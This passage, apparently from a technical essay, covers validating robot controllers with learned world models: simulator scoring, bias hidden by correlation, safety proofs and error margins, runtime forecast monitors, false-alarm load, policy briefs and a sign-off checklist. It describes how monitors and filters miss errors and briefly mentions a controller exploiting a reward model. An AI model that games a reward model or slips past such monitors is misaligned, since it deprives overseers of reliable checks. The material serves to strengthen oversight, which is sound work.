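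The same experiment could compare ways of showing uncertainty, which these user studies also leave open. A single clip doesn't show uncertainty, and an average of several possible futures may show a cup halfway between standing and falling, which will never happen. One alternative is to run the plan through every model in an ensemble, report that the cup fell in 3 of 20 rollouts, and let the overseer watch one of the three. The overseer would then know that the cup could fall, though people might take "0 of 20" to mean that it won't, even when all 20 models share an error.

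## Testing the controller before deployment and checking its forecasts in use

Developers can test a controller before any overseer has to rely on it, but tests on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) notes that 2,500 trials of one well-known robot policy took 100 hours of human work. Developers therefore increasingly test controllers in a learned simulator, a world model that stands in for the robot and its surroundings.

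### Scoring a controller in a learned simulator

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Take the first camera image from a real recording.
2. Give it to the controller, which no longer learns, and let it choose a short sequence of actions.
3. Have the world model generate the images that would follow.
4. Give these images to the controller, and repeat until the task ends or time runs out.
5. Let a person or a vision-language model judge whether the generated video shows success.

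The predicted success rate is the share of simulated runs that succeed. To check the simulator, the developer runs the same controllers on the real robot and compares the predicted and real success rates. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 when the points lie near a rising straight line on a plot of predicted against real rates. The Spearman correlation depends only on how closely the two sets of rates agree on the ranking of the controllers. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the predicted and real rates, in percentage points.

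Some tests leave out step 4. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model reached a Pearson correlation of 0.983 over six policies, each tested in 90 sessions, but it received the action sequences from those sessions. These actions hint at what happened, because a controller that has missed a grasp may open the gripper and try again. The result shows that the model can infer the outcome of known actions, which is easier than predicting how a controller will react to what it sees.

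The judge in step 5 also makes errors. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos on a four-level scale. On more than 5,000 videos, its scores matched human scores exactly 87.8 percent of the time and were within one level 99.2 percent of the time. But a judge that is one level off can mistake a failure for a success, because level 2 on their scale means the right outcome with poor image quality, and level 1 means the wrong outcome with good image quality.

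### ProWorld

Many robot controllers use measured joint positions as well as images. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that predicts both and returns them to the controller. Six of the seven rival models they list return only images.

The evaluation compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks, giving 12 pairs. The real rates came from 200 runs on a local robot, or about 17 per pair. A run took about 25 rounds of the loop. A vision-language model judged the generated videos.

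| Simulator | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld without simulated failures | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 12 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.95 means the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.99, even if we treat the pairs as independent. Sampling error could easily account for the difference between the last two rows, but ProWorld's lead over Ctrl-World is too large for that.

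The simulated failures matter more than those two rows suggest. Most robot recordings show successful work, which encourages a world model to hallucinate success after a missed grasp. To get examples of failure, Wang and colleagues replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the arm shifted slightly to one side. They kept the replays in which the object barely left its place, and these made up 10 percent of the data for the final adaptation to the robot. The straight lines they fitted to the 12 pairs give these predictions:

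| Real success rate | Predicted without simulated failures | Predicted with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

The correlation hardly changed, but the inflation for the weakest policies fell by almost half. On this line, a policy that never succeeds still gets a predicted success rate of 11 percent, and ProWorld overrates every policy whose real rate is below about 58 percent.

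Wang and colleagues also ran two policies on six harder tasks, such as tying a knot. Most of these tasks took more than 80 rounds. They report that the predicted rates still followed the real ones when people judged the videos. But objects deform and drift in very long rollouts.

### WorldArena and the limits of a simulator's score

Ctrl-World, which did worst in the ProWorld comparison, had come out best on an earlier benchmark. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, trained five versions of one policy on 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent of a dataset. They ran each version inside several world models and compared its success with the result in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator. *BWM* (2026), which introduces a rival simulator, lists the Pearson correlations:

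| World model | Correlation with RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 |
| IRASim | 0.658 |
| RoboScape | 0.863 |
| WoW | 0.959 |
| BWM | 0.978 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 |

This is an easier test than ProWorld's. Each correlation uses five points, each an average over 50 tasks, and the policies differ mainly in how much data they had. Shang and colleagues found that Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 consistently gave higher success rates than RoboTwin did, and they suspect that both models had partly overfitted to successful recordings. Image quality can't replace the comparison either, since WorldArena's combined video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.36 with success when the models planned actions.

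*BWM* also reports a test on a physical robot, with one fixed policy and 25 runs per task. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Real robot | Ctrl-World | Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | BWM, successes only | BWM, failures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towel | 64 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Open drawer | 56 | 80 | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| Stack cups | 52 | 56 | 68 | 64 | 44 |
| Push ball to target | 32 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 36 |
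| Push block off platform | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Wipe whiteboard | 36 | 80 | 96 | 84 | 24 |
| Mean absolute error | | 28.0 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 14.7 |

Ctrl-World's correlation across these six tasks was about 0.19, compared with 0.986 on WorldArena. Developers of competing systems ran both tests in which Ctrl-World did badly, and they may have tuned it less carefully than their own systems. Still, the three results differ too much to assume that a simulator's score will hold for a new robot or a new set of tasks.

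Adding failed runs to the training data made a much larger difference to BWM than to ProWorld. One likely reason is that ProWorld's training data already included recordings of robot policies, including their mistakes, before the simulated failures were added.

Some common video measures can give higher scores to worse predictions. Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 generated segments from a public competition, joined them into episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and had people score the episodes against what the real robot had done. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with these scores, because a model that ignores the robot's actions and produces a still image has a perfectly stable background.

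### Why a high correlation can hide an unsafe controller

Correlation is not affected by a constant error or a change of scale. Suppose four controllers really succeed 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, and the simulator predicts 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent. The correlation is 1, but an overseer who relies on these predictions and requires a 60 percent success rate would approve the second controller, which fails half the time.

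A model can also underestimate how well a policy will perform. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model with a correlation of 0.91 underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, so someone using it to choose a policy might have rejected the best one. The paper's own simulator ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

A simulator can predict the correct success rate and still be wrong about individual runs. Suppose a controller fails in 20 of 100 real runs, and the simulator, started from the same 100 images, also shows 20 failures. If only 10 of those failures are in the same runs, the predicted success rate of 80 percent is correct, but the simulator missed half of the real failures. A developer should therefore pair every real run with a simulated one and report the share of real failures that the simulator also showed. An average error near zero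 can't replace this check, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *DreamTrue*'s predicted success rates were off by 7 points on average, but their average bias was only 0.4 points.

A success rate also treats all failures alike. One controller may fail by stopping short of the target and another by dropping the cup on someone's foot. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares how often each kind of failure occurs in the simulator and in reality, and finds that the two broadly agree for several policies. This comparison is closer to what an overseer needs, although the correlation between simulated and real success rates, 0.88, is lower than several of those above.

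Rare harms are the hardest to test for. If a controller hits a person's hand once in 1,000 runs, a test of 200 real runs has an 82 percent chance of missing the problem. It takes about 3,000 runs without a hit to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A simulator can supply that many runs. *RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight policies in 100 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and its rankings agreed more closely with real ones as the number of trials grew. But extra runs reduce only sampling uncertainty, so they won't show the risk if the world model never generates a hit.

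Policies trained inside a world model also need an independent test. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training policies inside learned environments improved their performance in a physics simulator, but severe gaps remained on physical robots, above all in tasks with sustained contact. The test simulator should therefore be built from different data than the world model, and the selected controller should then go through new physical trials, because results from the trials used to select it will tend to overstate its performance.

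### What a proof about a learned model covers

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for all runs, instead of testing a sample of them. An engineer might try to prove that the cup stays on the table for the next H steps from every starting position in a certain region. The proof needs equations for how the cup moves. If those equations come from a learned dynamics model, the proof applies to the model and may not hold for the real cup. For example, if the model overestimates friction, the real cup may slide off the table even though the proof is correct.

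To apply the result to the real arm, the engineer needs a bound on the model's error. If the one-step error never exceeds ε in any state the real arm can reach, the compounding error at step t is at most ε(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1), with L now measured for the model and controller together. The engineer then has to prove that the predicted cup stays at least that far from the edge at step t.

With an error of 0.1 centimetres per step and L = 1.1, the margin widens from 0.6 centimetres at 5 steps to 5.7 at 20 and 116 at 50. A proof covering 50 steps would require the cup to stay more than a metre from every edge, which rules out most tables. With L = 0.9, a margin of 1 centimetre is enough for any number of steps. A controller that pulls the cup back towards its target after a disturbance is therefore much easier to certify, even with the same model.

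In a random world, the margin is a probability. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, Lobel and Parr's overlap argument gives

real probability of harm within H steps ≤ probability in the model + 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ

With δ = 0.001 and a proof that the model never predicts harm, the real probability of harm is at most 2 percent over 20 steps and at most 63 percent over 1,000 steps.

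Both formulas require a worst-case error, which an engineer can only estimate from recordings. Proving that the cup stays 5 centimetres from the edge also requires the cup's position, which can be hard to get from a model that generates video. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* found that only 6 of 163 papers on such systems described one that lets a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Without that access, the engineer has to add a detector that finds the cup in the generated image, and the margin has to cover the detector's errors too.

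In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building whole AI systems around such proofs, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has a model of the world, a specification of what counts as harm, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in the model. Unlike a test, a proof covers starting positions that no tester thought of. The developer also has to write down the assumptions, and an outsider can check the proof without trusting whoever produced it.

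The main objection to safety proofs is that the hard part becomes building the model and writing the specification. Nobody has a proven error bound for a model of a kitchen with people in it. Someone also has to define harm precisely, and the proof doesn't cover any harm the definition leaves out. Wide safety margins may rule out nearly every useful action. Supporters can reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions like these, and that a proof at least makes them explicit.

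I think the objection is decisive against a proof about everything the arm might do in the kitchen, but weak against a proof of a narrower claim, such as that the arm can always stop before the cup reaches the edge. Proving this claim takes a model of the arm, its brakes and the table over a fraction of a second. The controller can then plan with any model, as long as a simple program checks before each movement that the arm will still be able to stop in time afterwards.

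### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Once the controller is at work, each short forecast becomes a test that the world marks a moment later. A monitor can use this as follows:

1. Several times a second, store the model's forecast for half a second ahead, based on the actions the controller is about to take.
2. Half a second later, compare it with the measurements, separately for each variable that matters for safety, such as the cup's tilt and its distance from the edge.
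3. Divide each error by its usual size and keep the largest result as the score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from held-out recordings of the same controller working normally. If 1 percent of the scores in those recordings exceed it, about 1 percent of checks during normal operation will raise a false alarm, provided conditions stay the same.

This monitor can catch an error that every model in an ensemble shares, because it compares the forecast with what happened rather than with another model's forecast. If the table is wet and the cup slides further than all the models predict, the score rises even though the models agree. However, the monitor reacts late. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres before a half-second forecast can be checked, so the monitor helps prevent later mistakes more than the current one.

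A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and replaces an action before it is carried out if the model predicts that the action would leave no safe way to continue. But a filter that relies on a learned model may mistake an unfamiliar situation for a safe one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high model uncertainty as a hazard, so their filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. They set the uncertainty threshold from calibration data and tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm.

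Failures are scarce in most recordings, so Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a detector only on successful runs. It raises an alarm when a new run departs from them. Setting the alarm threshold on successful runs limits how often the detector interrupts good work, but does not guarantee how many failures it will catch. To measure that, a developer has to cause failures on purpose, for example with a heavier cup or a wet table, and record how many the detector catches and how long before the harm each alarm comes.

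Zou adds that a system in use has to keep checking the assumptions behind its approval. A vehicle tested in good visibility needs to detect fog and determine how it affects safe driving. For the arm, the assumptions might include the weight of the cup, the lighting and the absence of children. A forecast monitor may miss a violated assumption until something goes wrong, so each assumption needs its own check where a sensor can provide one.

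### How many alarms a person can handle

A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. If a person needs 30 seconds to look into each one, an hour's false alarms take three hours to investigate. If there is one real problem an hour, only 1 alarm in 361 is genuine, so people will soon learn to dismiss them.

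Requiring three alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the checks were independent, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same moment. With independent checks, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. Suppose instead that after one false alarm, the next check has an 80 percent chance of raising another. The 360 alarms then come in about 72 bursts an hour, and 46 of those bursts last for at least three checks.

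A better approach is to set the threshold for a whole task. The developer takes the highest score from each of 999 normal carries, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 990th as the threshold. If future carries resemble the recorded ones, at most 1 percent of them will raise a false alarm. At 60 carries an hour, that is about one false alarm every 100 minutes, which a person can manage. This threshold is higher, so the monitor will miss some smaller errors.

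The lower threshold is still useful if no person has to respond to it. The arm could slow down for a second at each of the 72 bursts, which would take up 2 percent of the hour. Above the higher threshold, it should put the cup down or stop, and only then call someone. A person needs several seconds to understand a scene, so someone handed control in mid-movement could not decide what to do in time. Stopping is not always safe, for instance when the arm is holding a hot drink over someone's lap, so the developer has to choose and test the fallback for each stage of the task.

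If the number of alarms rises steadily over weeks, the gripper may be wearing out or the kitchen may have changed. In either case, the evidence used for approval no longer describes the system in use.

### What policy proposals ask of those who rely on learned environments

Rules for AI have mostly dealt with what a system produces and what it is allowed to do. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that world models call for a third kind of rule, about whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. In the brief's example, a car trained in a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain learns to drive too fast, but scores well if it is tested in the same model.

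The brief concludes that no existing benchmark, WorldArena included, gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Until better methods exist, it wants existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests. It also asks for:

- independent evaluation, in which the developer neither runs the test nor chooses its conditions;
- access for public buyers to any vendor simulator that serves as evidence of safety;
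- a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did;
- monitoring and incident reports after deployment.

These requests fit the technical evidence well. The results for Ctrl-World show how much a test's result depends on who chooses the test. But the brief sets no limit on model error and no minimum number of field trials, so a regulator would have to set both. A record of the inferred state is of little use if that state is a list of unnamed numbers, as in MuZero. Storing the forecast as well would let an investigator see whether the model failed to predict the harm or the controller went ahead despite the prediction.

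Zhang and colleagues advise against rigid regulation at this stage. They disclose that the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that one of them, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, which builds world models.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* says that whoever deploys the system must show that the environment is valid for the particular use before anyone trusts the system. The record must also include the versions of the model and simulator, any safety layer's decisions, and every human intervention. Two of the publication's questions are easy to overlook: who approved the evidence, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

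### What a sign-off file should contain

For the cup-carrying arm, an overseer could reasonably ask for these items before signing:

- **Forecast error.** Error curves for each safety-relevant variable on unseen recordings, with the upper percentiles and a trivial predictor for comparison.
- **Horizon.** Real or simulated returns at several planning horizons, with the reason for the one chosen.
- **Ranking.** The results of the fixed-candidate test, including starting states in which a mistake would be dangerous.
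- **Coverage.** The outcomes the model had to learn to predict, such as breakage and the distance to a hand, and the number of recordings that contain each.
- **Exploitation.** Predicted and real return throughout training, and the reward model's scores for recordings of real failures.
- **Simulator check.** Paired real and simulated runs, with the share of real failures that the simulator also showed, by type of failure.
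- **Proofs, if any.** The exact property, the assumed model error, the horizon and the safety margin.
- **Human oversight.** The share of harmful plans that people stopped when the forecast was right and when it was wrong.
- **Monitoring.** False alarms per hour, the share of deliberately caused faults that the monitor caught, the warning time, and a test of each fallback.
- **Authority.** The versions of the model and controller that the file covers, the changes that require new tests, and the name of the person who can withdraw approval.
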